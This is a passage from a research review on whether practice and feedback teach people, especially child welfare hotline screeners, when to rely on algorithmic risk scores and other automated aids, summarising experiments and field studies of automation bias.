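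The decision can also change the outcome, in courts as well as in child welfare. Imagine that a court sends reminders to 40 defendants, each correctly scored as having a 50 percent chance of missing a hearing without one. The reminders reduce the number who miss their hearings from 20 to 12. A judge who looks only at the results will think the score exaggerated the risk by 20 percentage points, and may stop sending the reminders.

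Practice on old cases doesn't solve either problem, because the records contain only the outcomes that past decisions allowed. A trainer can fill the gaps with experienced workers' decisions, but these may also be wrong. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) warns that measuring a model's performance against human decisions that contain errors can be misleading. It recommends having outside experts check such decisions, or following up the cases to see whether the decisions were correct. The same precautions would make sense before an agency grades trainees against its experienced workers.

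The concern about screeners comes from how their work is organised, not from any experiment on risk scores. Researchers could test it by showing trainees only the outcomes their own decisions would have revealed.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Many screeners almost never learn how their cases turned out, yet they still form opinions about the score. Lu and Yin studied how people do this in three experiments on Mechanical Turk. Participants read about speed dates and predicted whether one partner would want to meet the other again. They first answered alone, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and gave a final answer.

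In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 dates that most people feel sure about, then 10 that most people feel unsure about. The researchers chose the model's predictions for the first 20 so that they matched the majority view on 40, 70 or 100 percent of the dates, depending on the version. The model was right exactly 70 percent of the time in all three versions, so how often it agreed with the majority did not indicate how accurate it was. Participants never learned the outcomes. Everyone saw the same model predictions for the last 10 dates.

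People who had seen more agreement switched to the model's answer more often when their own first answer differed from it. Switching differed by about half a standard deviation between the lowest and highest levels of agreement. These people also thought the model was more accurate and competent. But they relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they hadn't learned when to follow it.

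Agreement with a tool can help people judge its accuracy when they are usually right themselves and the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs. If people are right in 90 percent of the cases they feel sure about, a tool that is right 80 percent of the time will agree with them in 74 percent of those cases, and one that is right 60 percent of the time will agree in 58 percent, so the better tool stands out. If people are right in only 60 percent of those cases, the figures are 56 and 52 percent, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. Shared errors are a worse problem, because a tool that makes exactly the same mistakes as a person will always agree with that person. A screener who wrongly believes that callers in custody disputes nearly always lie will be impressed by a tool that gives such families low scores, and suspicious of one that could correct the mistake.

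Telling people once how accurate the model has been seems to weaken this habit. In the second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 dates that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 percent of them. People relied more on the more accurate model, and Lu and Yin detected no overall effect of earlier agreement. When the model was accurate, people who had often disagreed with it seemed to rely on it slightly more, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves. They had reason to, since anyone who agrees with an 80-percent-accurate model only half the time can't have been right in more than 70 percent of cases.

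In the third experiment, when people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, disagreeing with it on others they felt sure about made them rely on it less. When they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about, confident disagreement made no detectable difference. People who doubt their own ability may therefore miss a useful warning. This evidence is weaker because the researchers analysed only 308 of 402 participants, selected by their behaviour during the experiment to make the levels of agreement comparable.

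Feedback on individual cases may not stop people from preferring a tool that makes human-like errors. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), people saw how a decision aid had done after each question in a first phase. They still rated aids with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than aids with the opposite pattern of errors.

The effect looks weaker for a risk score. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, earlier agreement with the rearrest algorithm barely changed how much participants followed it. Agreement did make them more confident in their predictions, but only if they hadn't learned the outcomes. The two experiments' results may differ because most of the rearrest practice cases were hard, so people had less reason to treat their own answers as a test of the algorithm. People may also judge a tool for predicting crime differently from one for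 predicting romance.

Novices in Kawakami and colleagues' experiment, who used case narratives to learn when to rely on the model, may also have trusted the score more when it agreed with their own reading of the narrative. Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy is sensible for novices who read narratives well, but those who don't may come to rely on the score mainly when it matches their misreading.

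## Which other forms of practice and feedback have improved reliance on automated aids?

Feedback has a better record with alarms and detection aids than with risk scores. Learning whether a suitcase contained a knife shows at once whether the aid was right about that suitcase, while one missed court date shows almost nothing about whether a score of 30 percent was accurate. Some researchers who study alarms and detection aids have also made an aid fail on purpose during practice, and others have picked practice cases that show where an aid is weak. Most of their participants were students or paid online workers doing tasks very different from child welfare screening, so the results are better evidence of what makes learning possible than of how much screeners would learn.

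### A good aid, a bad aid, and feedback on both

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students at Tel Aviv University a simulated quality-control job. The students judged from pictures of vertical bars whether each product was faulty. Faulty and sound products had bars of different average length, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could sort them perfectly. A second after each picture appeared, an aid displayed "Sort out" or "Pass". The aid was right 90 percent of the time for half of the students and 70 percent of the time for the other half. The researchers had adjusted the bars so that people working alone would do worse than the more accurate aid and better than the less accurate one. Half of the students with each aid also saw "you were right" or "you were wrong" after every decision.

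Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance as sensitivity, or d′, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(share of faulty products removed) − z(share of sound products removed)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The last column below converts d′ into the percentage of correct decisions for a person who is equally prone to both kinds of error.

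| | d′ | Correct, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| With the better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| With the better aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| The better aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| With the weaker aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| With the weaker aid and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |
| The weaker aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |

When students used the better aid with feedback, their performance rose most of the way from their unaided level to the aid's, though they could have done slightly better by copying the aid every time. Without feedback, the better aid did not reliably improve their performance. With the weaker aid, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback made no difference.

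Feedback seems to have helped mainly by making students follow the aid more. Students could judge the aid's quality to some extent, since those with the better aid trusted it more after practice and followed it more. But those with the weaker aid also followed it a little more with feedback, whereas Wiczorek and Meyer wanted them to follow it less.

Ignoring the aid is right only if it adds nothing. If its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, someone who is right 81 percent of the time could reach about 84 percent by letting an aid that is right 70 percent of the time decide the borderline cases. A risk score could help in the same way even when the screener is more accurate than the score. The students did not get this benefit from the weaker aid.

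All 80 students made 80 practice decisions with their aid and learned after each one whether they were right. Half of them then got no feedback during the 200 decisions that counted. The experiment therefore compares continuing feedback with stopping it, and a trained screener would be in the position of the students whose feedback stopped. After 80 practice decisions with feedback, the students did not reliably do better with an aid that was right nine times in ten than they had done alone.

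Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to work by raising trust in the aid or reducing overconfidence. Trust hardly changed and confidence rose, perhaps because students were rating their joint performance with the aid. The researchers now suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, taking some of its advice even when it is poor and making some decisions themselves even when the aid is better than they are. Among other remedies, Wiczorek and Meyer suggest telling people how competent they and the aid are, and training them to recognise situations that are hard for the aid and easy for a person, or the reverse.

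People can also appear to adjust to an aid without any feedback. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people on Mechanical Turk whether a pattern of squares, split 51 to 49, was mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants answered, saw an aid's answer and could then switch. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. The 80 people in the analysis never learned the right answers, and their stated trust in the aid barely changed. Yet their switch rate drifted upwards in the first group and downwards in the second. The difference between the two trends was clear, although neither trend was clear by itself.

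People can switch to an aid's answer more often when the aid is more accurate without having learned anything about the aid. Suppose someone switches whenever they feel unsure and never when they feel sure. If the aid is always right, it disagrees with them only when they are wrong. People tend to be unsure when they are wrong, so this person will switch often. If the aid's answers are random, many disagreements will fall on cases where the person is confident and correct, so they will switch less often. Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback would help people judge their own performance, but no one in their experiment received any.

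### Practice in which the aid fails

A different problem is that people stop checking an aid that works nearly all the time, a habit researchers call complacency, and are then unprepared when it fails. The obvious remedy is to let them see it fail before a failure matters.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested practice with an aid that sometimes failed. The 24 participants, one of whom was later excluded, were engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which they had to click on to see. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two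 of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute stretch how well they had detected faults. The other half practised with an aid that never failed.

In the test that followed, the alarm worked for the first nine faults but not for the tenth. Of the students who had only had the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extreme state. Two of the 11 students (18 percent) who had practised with faults that did not trigger the alarm also failed to notice it in time. The students who had practised this way had also been checking the system more often while it seemed to be working normally, with 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

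The two groups were about level, at 22 and 18 percent, by the next silent fault, which came three faults later. The first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the planned failures. The advantage of planned failures is that people experience their first failure in a simulator.

Practice with silent alarms did not make the students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. For the last fault, the alarm sounded but the diagnosis was wrong, and 74 percent of the students followed it, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully but paid no more attention to the system when the alarm was silent.

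The researchers see this as encouraging because people can evidently judge different parts of one device separately. But it also means that training has to include every kind of failure that matters. If screeners learn in the same way, practice on misleadingly low scores would not make them less likely to accept a misleadingly high one.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 students on a later version of the same simulation. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this last diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This difference is consistent with the other results, but it is only suggestive because it rests on 11 errors. The number of correct diagnoses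 before the last one made no detectable difference.

Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered over the next roughly ten correct diagnoses, but never to the level of students who had seen no failure. In the groups with the longer run, however, students who had met an early failure checked 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others, and this gap lasted the whole session.

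Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to recognise the error. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them straight afterwards, most of the five seemed not to have taken in what they had looked at. So a training course that checks whether screeners open a family's records, as an agency's software easily could, would miss any screener who opens them but doesn't compare them with the score.

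*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known 2010 review, is more pessimistic about training. Its abstract says that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following bad automated advice, and that both experts and beginners are susceptible. The spacecraft experiments are compatible with much of this. In one group that received only instructions, 80 percent were unprepared for a silent alarm, and practice with 20 correct diagnoses in a row is the kind of simple practice that doesn't help. Experiencing a failure did reduce errors, but some students in each experiment still made them.

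The simulation also made the lesson unusually easy to learn. A correct repair took 60 seconds and the alarm stayed red after a wrong one, so students soon found out when they had ordered the wrong repair. The readings always showed whether the advice was right, so suspicious students could check it and still accept good advice. More suspicion therefore did little harm beyond taking up time. A screener who becomes suspicious of a score has no such readings to check, and may override more scores, including good ones.

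### Professional baggage screeners

Years on the job are a form of practice, and airport screeners also get regular training with known answers. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who had never done the work. Everyone searched X-ray images for guns and knives, and a random half of each group had an automated aid. The aid flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or pointed to the wrong object. Participants knew only that it might fail.

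The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49 but made no real difference to the professionals', which was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. The difference in how much the aid helped the two groups just missed the usual threshold for significance. Yet the professionals agreed with the aid more often. They reported a weapon in 76 percent of the cases where it signalled one, compared with 58 percent for the students, and accepted 96 percent of its "no target" messages, compared with 88 percent for the students.

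Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience had given the professionals a better sense of the aid's reliability, since about 75 percent of its alerts were right and the professionals followed about that many. But people who are good at finding weapons will agree with a good aid without consulting it. The average scores of those who worked without the aid imply that professionals found about 76 percent of the weapons and raised false alarms on 6 percent of harmless bags, while students found 48 percent and raised false alarms on 11 percent. If three quarters of the alerts were right, professionals would have agreed with roughly 60 percent of them without the aid, and students with roughly 40 percent. That gap of about 20 points is as large as the one the researchers observed, so the professionals' greater skill at finding weapons is enough to explain it.

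Expertise in the task is therefore separate from skill in using the aid, and this experiment gives evidence only about expertise. The experiment also did not assign people to become screeners, so the professionals differed from the students in more than experience. They were on average almost 20 years older and had passed a selection process. An aid may help an agency's newest staff most, so a trial of training that recruits only novices could find a benefit that experienced screeners would not get.

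### Choosing cases that show where an aid is weak

In all of these studies, people had to work out any pattern in the aid's failures for themselves. A group at MIT has tried choosing practice cases that make the pattern easier to see. The first version of their method is in Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, and a later version is the system for spotting traffic lights that MIT News described.

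The method starts from a set of old cases with known answers, together with a record or an estimate of how people do on them alone. For each case one can then say who was the better guide, the person or the AI. A program next looks for regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which the same party is usually the better guide. It prefers regions where a rule would change the most mistakes into right answers:

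gain = mistakes under the trainee's present habit − mistakes if the trainee followed the rule

Suppose trainees usually accept the AI's answer. Among 60 photographs of empty highways at night, the AI is wrong on 24 and people alone would be wrong on 9, so the rule "ignore the AI on empty highways at night" gains 15 right answers. Among 200 photographs of city streets at dusk, the AI is wrong on 50 and people alone would be wrong on 46, so a similar rule gains only 4. The program selects the highways first. It then recalculates, assuming the trainee has learned that rule, and looks for the next region.

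This procedure is based on the 2021 paper's assumption that a person facing a new case recalls similar ones from training and does what worked there, and otherwise falls back on habit. If that is right, and if people never apply a lesson to cases where it is wrong, choosing examples one at a time achieves at least 63 percent of the improvement that the best possible set of the same size would give. This guarantee is a mathematical result about idealized learners, so the procedure has to be tested on real people.

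For each example, the trainee first decides the case, including whether to use the AI. The trainer then shows the right answer, how the AI did, and whether the trainee should have relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Next, the trainee sees two contrasting cases from the edge of the region, one just inside it and one just outside, where the advice is reversed. Finally, the trainee writes a rule stating what these cases have in common and whether to rely on the AI for them.

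Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested whether studying examples teaches people when to rely on an AI. They had 150 Mechanical Turk workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI. To make the lessons clear, they made the AI always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. One group of 50 studied nine selected examples with contrasting cases. Another group of 50 studied examples chosen by an existing method, without contrasting cases. The third group had no teaching but, unlike the others, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

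On 15 test questions, people taught with the selected examples scored an average of 58.2 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, compared with 57.6 for people who had no teaching and 52.9 for people taught with the other method. The similar scores of the first two groups are hard to interpret because the untaught group had extra information. Teaching seemed to help people recognise when to answer for themselves, but they also left the AI to answer more of the questions it got wrong.

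Half of those who studied the selected examples wrote down the right rules, and they scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the rest. Many of the others had looked for the pattern in the wrong place, for example in the type of question instead of its topic. People who find the pattern may also be better readers, so knowing the rules may not account for all of the nine-point difference. Still, half of the learners missed the intended rules after nine well-chosen examples with full feedback, even though the AI was perfect on some topics and very poor on others, which is a plainer pattern than any real risk score has. Even people who had written the right rules, and could reread them during the test, often failed to apply them.

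### Stating the rule for the trainee

The group responded by having a language model write the rule instead of asking trainees to find it (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*). A program gives the model descriptions of some cases inside a region and some outside, and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. The program then looks for cases that the description fits badly and prompts the model again. In the paper's example, the first description of some night-time highway pictures omits that the roads are nearly empty. The program finds a picture of a busy city street that matches the description too closely, and the next versions add the missing detail.

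Trainees still decide each case first and then learn whether they and the AI were right. The lesson then states the rule and shows how accurate people and the AI are in that region, along with a gallery of similar cases. Trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong. Before the lessons, everyone reads a card with general facts about the AI. For blurred road photographs, the card lists an accuracy of 78 percent for the AI and 72 percent for people. It also lists the AI's accuracy on pictures with more than five traffic lights (90 percent) and on pictures with one to four (62 percent).

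About 50 people took part in each condition, and each judged 20 blurred photographs:

| Traffic lights | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, card only | 77.2% |
| Card, then practice and feedback without stated rules | 80.4% |
| Card, then full lessons | 82.6% |
| Card, full lessons and a recommendation on screen | 79.9% |
| Card and a recommendation on screen, no lessons | 81.4% |

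The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over the card alone, or about one more correct photograph in every 20. No other condition differed reliably from the card alone. With the full lessons, people were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, and they decided faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8.

The evidence that the stated rules were responsible is weaker. Participants who had practice and feedback without the rules, on regions chosen by another method, scored 80.4 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for those who had the full lessons. That difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be chance. The paper treats the lack of a significant gain in the group without rules as a sign that familiarity with the task can't explain the benefit of the full lessons. But some of the improvement may have come from deciding a few cases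 and seeing the answers, and a course with only those steps would be cheaper to run.

The second task was answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. The lessons didn't improve accuracy on this task. People scored 75.0 percent with the card alone and 74.4 percent after the lessons. Lee, Mozannar and their co-workers offer two reasons. The model was far more accurate than people without its help, at 73 percent against 53, so there was less to gain from knowing when to ignore it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which often showed signs of uncertainty, so people could already see some of its weaknesses.

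The two tasks suggest that this sort of teaching is worthwhile when, as with the photographs, people and AI are about equally good but make different mistakes, and nothing on the screen plainly shows which mistakes are whose. A child welfare risk score is probably more like the photographs than the other task, since it comes without reasons and the screener knows things that it leaves out. In any setting, though, the rules describe only one version of one model. Allegheny County has changed its tool more than once, and each change could make the lessons out of date.

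### Clinicians with general training in AI

An agency might prefer a general course on AI, which would stay useful after any one model was replaced. A randomized trial from 2025 gives some idea of how well such a course protects people against automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial recruited doctors from several institutions in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

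NEJM Clinician reports that 44 of these doctors worked through six invented cases with the option to consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group, while the researchers had planted errors serious enough to matter to a patient in the suggestions for the other. About 70 percent of participants consulted it, and the doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

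Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice, even though they were free to ignore the tool. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because the researchers assigned the errors at random but trained everyone. Untrained doctors might have done far worse. The second group's lower score doesn't prove carelessness either, because good advice may have raised the first group's score. Adding two groups of untrained doctors, one given sound suggestions and the other flawed ones, would show whether the training helps, which an agency planning such a course would want to know.

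The course is also a different kind of training from the spacecraft practice. A doctor can know that language models make plausible mistakes and still not know which of today's six suggestions contains one. The students in Berlin whom the researchers had only warned about failures were in much the same position.

### What screening lacks

People learned most when they soon found out for certain whether the aid had been right, as they did in the tasks with bars, spacecraft and photographs, and with the physics questions in the 2026 chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues. Child maltreatment screeners can't get feedback like this, because they close many reports without an investigation and a child's removal from home is only a proxy for what they are judging.

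The missing answers make it especially hard to choose cases by region, because that requires knowing whether the person or the tool was the better guide in each old case. When a screener closed a report despite a high score, the archive usually doesn't show which was right. The program could therefore teach very little about when a high score can safely be set aside, which is one of the most useful lessons.

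Trainees also need to see errors during practice. One or two obvious failures were enough for the students in the spacecraft study, and a trainer can plant them. But a single outcome seldom shows that a risk score has failed, so a trainee would need to see a group of cases. If the removal rate is 10 percent for low-scoring families overall and 20 percent for those with almost no county records, it takes about 36 investigated families with almost no records for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. A trainee can't gather that much evidence from practice cases, but the county's analysts could gather it from the archive, at least for investigated reports. They could then state the rule directly, as the traffic-light lessons did, and use practice to teach screeners to recognise the families it applies to.

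There is more reason to hope that screeners can recognise such families. The experiments used cues that a person can notice, such as a topic, a dark highway or a silent alarm, and a screener can also notice an empty record or a caller who saw the child that morning. The score may well be predictably weak for some kinds of cases. But these can't be assumed to be as clearly defined as the ones in the experiments, where half of the learners still missed a pattern that had no exceptions.

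Some failures of a risk score can be clearly identified because they come from errors or gaps in the input data rather than from the prediction. The family may have moved to the county last month, or the software may have attached another person's jail record to the father. A trainer could plant such faults in old reports, let trainees decide, and then show them what they would have found by checking the records. This is close to the spacecraft training that worked, where readings could also show whether the aid was wrong. It would not help with reports in which the records are complete and correct but the caller's account contradicts the score. For those, the trainer would still need a standard other than removal before giving feedback.

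## Do working screeners learn from using a score on the job?

Full-time screeners see a risk score with nearly every report they handle, so they get far more practice than people in most of the experiments, though they get very little feedback. Field studies show that workers use scores selectively and often draw on information the score lacks. But none of these studies followed individual workers over time, so they can't show whether anyone became better at deciding when to rely on a score.

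### Newer and longer-serving screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, analysed 28,736 reports to Allegheny County's hotline from December 2016 to December 2019, leaving out those on which screeners had no discretion. Senior screeners were those who had handled at least 300 reports before the county introduced the AFST and at least 300 afterwards. Junior screeners had started after the tool was introduced and handled at least 300. All other screeners were classed as temporary.

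For each group, they estimated how much the chance of an investigation rose with each extra point on the score. They compared reports with similar allegations and families, and allowed for differences between supervisors and between months.

| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Reports per screener, on average | 1,062 | 613 | 148 |
| Rise in the chance of investigation per score point | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

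Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. As the score rose from 1 to 20, the chance of an investigation rose by about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior ones. Senior screeners investigated more reports at every score, and the gap was widest at low scores, where junior screeners closed many more reports.

The temporary staff's decisions don't fit the idea that experience teaches screeners to rely less on the score. These staff had used the tool least, yet they followed it no more closely than senior screeners did. Senior screeners differed from junior ones mainly in having done the job without a score, and they may have kept their old habits. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that screeners' strong confidence in their own judgement and infrequent contact with the tool could both reduce its use, but they couldn't test this.

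Screeners' experience wasn't randomly assigned, either. The senior group includes only people who stayed through the tool's introduction, and colleagues who left may have used it differently. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes give complex cases to more experienced staff. The average score of the calls was nearly the same for both groups, at 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the others, but the score doesn't measure everything that makes a call difficult.

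Part of the difference between junior and senior screeners may also come from when they worked. In a separate analysis of reports about Black and white children, the chance of an investigation rose by 0.6 percentage points with each extra score point up to July 2018, and by 1.9 points from February 2019. The main comparison allows the overall investigation rate to vary by month, but not how strongly that rate is related to the score. If the later months supplied 50 percent of junior screeners' reports and 26 percent of senior screeners', that alone could produce a difference between the groups of about 0.3 percentage points per score point, which is what the researchers found. Junior screeners joined only after the tool's launch, so a larger share of their reports likely came from the later months.

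The stronger relation in 2019 isn't good evidence of learning either. In December 2018 the county introduced a new version of the model with a different target, data and display, according to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Two months later the county fixed a fault that had been producing wrong scores. Screeners may have followed the score more closely because it had become more accurate.

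Cheng and Chouldechova also had no good record of which decisions were right, and they say they studied patterns of decisions, not their quality. The closer match between junior screeners' decisions and the score could reflect good use of a helpful tool or too much deference to it.

### Two years of faulty scores

The fault resembled a training exercise with planted errors, except that nobody told the screeners afterwards what they had missed. The software often fed the model a zero where the true figure was higher, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or close, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records.

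*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and Chouldechova estimated the size of the difference from 14,475 reports up to July 2018. When the displayed score was too low, an investigation was 12 percentage points more likely than for similar reports where the same score was correct. When it was too high, an investigation was about 4 points less likely.

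Screeners could produce this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. Suppose two groups of families all have a displayed score of 8. The score is correct for the first group, but the second should have had a 14 because the model did not count several earlier referrals. A screener who reads every record but never looks at the score might investigate 35 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second. The screener would be responding only to the worse records in the second group, even though the difference would look like correction of the tool's errors.

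Screeners probably weren't ignoring the score altogether, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also found a marked change in decisions after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that decisions matched predicted removal risk more closely than before. Such before-and-after comparisons show that the tool affected behaviour, but the change could have happened in the first week, so they don't show whether screeners learned from practice.

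Experience made no detectable difference to how screeners handled the faulty scores. Among reports that didn't fall under the mandatory protocol, the investigation rate was higher when the score was too low, by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. The temporary staff had handled about 150 reports each, yet they did as well as people who had handled over 1,000. Screeners seem to have needed only to read a family's records carefully, which the temporary staff could already do.

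It was harder for screeners to offset scores that were too high. Outside the mandatory protocol, these scores produced no clear change in any group. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that such errors may be harder to spot, or that staff may worry more about missing an endangered child than about investigating needlessly. Both explanations are plausible. Practice on examples might help if screeners can't recognise an inflated score, but if they recognise it and investigate anyway to be safe, the agency would have to decide whether it wants them to stop.

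The fault lasted from the tool's launch in August 2016 until February 2019. In those two and a half years, screeners as a group remained unaware that scores sometimes failed to reflect the records in front of them. A screener who saw a low score for a family with a long history could always assume the score was low for a good reason.

### How workers made sense of the score

Recorded meetings show some of this reasoning as it happened. Wildeman and three co-authors studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Small teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports for an average of 12 minutes each. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score, and told those teams to look it up only after discussing the report and reaching a first assessment.

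When the score agreed with the team's view, workers accepted it and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middle scores frustrating. After seeing a 12, one worker said, "That's a very neutral number for me." Another called such scores "useless".

The middle scores were more informative than these workers realised, because the screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score. Using these percentages, the team could have chosen a level of risk that it considered worth investigating, but workers discussed only the score from 1 to 20. Workers in the larger Colorado trial described below also seem to have discussed only the score. In that trial, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance.

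Teams in Douglas County sometimes guessed the score before looking it up. This resembles the guessing exercise that Kawakami and colleagues sketched for training, and the workers got immediate feedback because they could see the true score with one click. They had learned, or assumed, that a long history with the agency meant a high score. But one worker guessed 8, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8", although the surprise could have prompted a search for something the team had overlooked.

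When workers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to history or to particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. Some of these arguments were sound. The tool didn't use the current report, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured in a fight with a parent. Other arguments were guesses. Workers blamed inflated scores on parental drinking without knowing how the model weighted it, and often assumed that parents' criminal records affected the score, although the Douglas County model didn't use them.

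A team that accepts the score when it agrees with their own judgment, and explains away every disagreement, will learn almost nothing about the score. The workers in these meetings didn't find out what later happened to the families, so they had no obvious way to tell which of their explanations were right. Lu and Yin's participants behaved similarly, taking agreement as a sign of accuracy when they weren't told the outcomes.

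The researchers found only two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score. In one, a team had planned to close a vague report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16, because it couldn't rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed adding the new concerns to their investigation. Both scores led the teams to reconsider doubts that the reports had already raised.

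Only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the score, so the two changes are a somewhat larger share of the opportunities than they first appear. The score may also have influenced decisions without anyone mentioning it. The researchers found no overall relation between scores and decisions, but with so few reports they could have missed a modest one. Wildeman and co-authors note suggestive evidence from the larger trial in the same county that workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

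These transcripts are valuable because they record real deliberations, although the workers knew they were being filmed. They can't show whether individual workers learned, because the researchers often told speakers apart by their clothes and couldn't recognise the same person from one meeting to the next. The recordings also come from the tool's early days, when most workers had seen few scores. A worker who dismissed a score of 15 that month might have treated it differently a year later.

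Interviews can cover a longer period, but they depend on workers knowing how their own behaviour has changed. In the county studied in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), usage records suggested that workers consulted the score more over time, contrary to the impression that conversations with screeners gave. The pressure that Allegheny's screeners described to interviewers helps to explain how they used the tool, but it doesn't show whether they used it well.

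### Better outcomes without closer agreement

A larger trial in another Colorado county found that a score can help even when teams don't follow it more closely. *Better Together?* covers 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. About 170 workers served on the teams during the trial, and they wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

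Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. That drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the drop in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment meets it. Hospital records are a better test than later removals because child welfare workers don't decide who goes to hospital.

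With the score, teams became better at choosing among children with similar scores. They did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores, and they investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the score. The tool would therefore seem to have had no effect if judged only by how closely decisions matched the score.

Suppose 100 reports have high scores, and in 20 of them an investigation would prevent serious harm to a child. Without the score, a team investigates 30 of the reports and reaches 8 of those 20 children. With the score, it still investigates 30 but reaches 13, so five more children get help even though the team agrees with the score exactly as often as before. This can happen if the score summarizes the family's history and leaves workers more time for the new allegation. A team that sees a score of 17 no longer has to work out whether the family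 has a troubled past, and can ask what has changed since the last investigation, such as a new partner who moved in a week ago.

The teams' notes fit this explanation. When the teams could see the score, they mentioned custody or other children in the household 4.1 percentage points more often, and used words about time and change, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that showing the teams any number would have worked in much the same way, by reminding them to think about the family's history.

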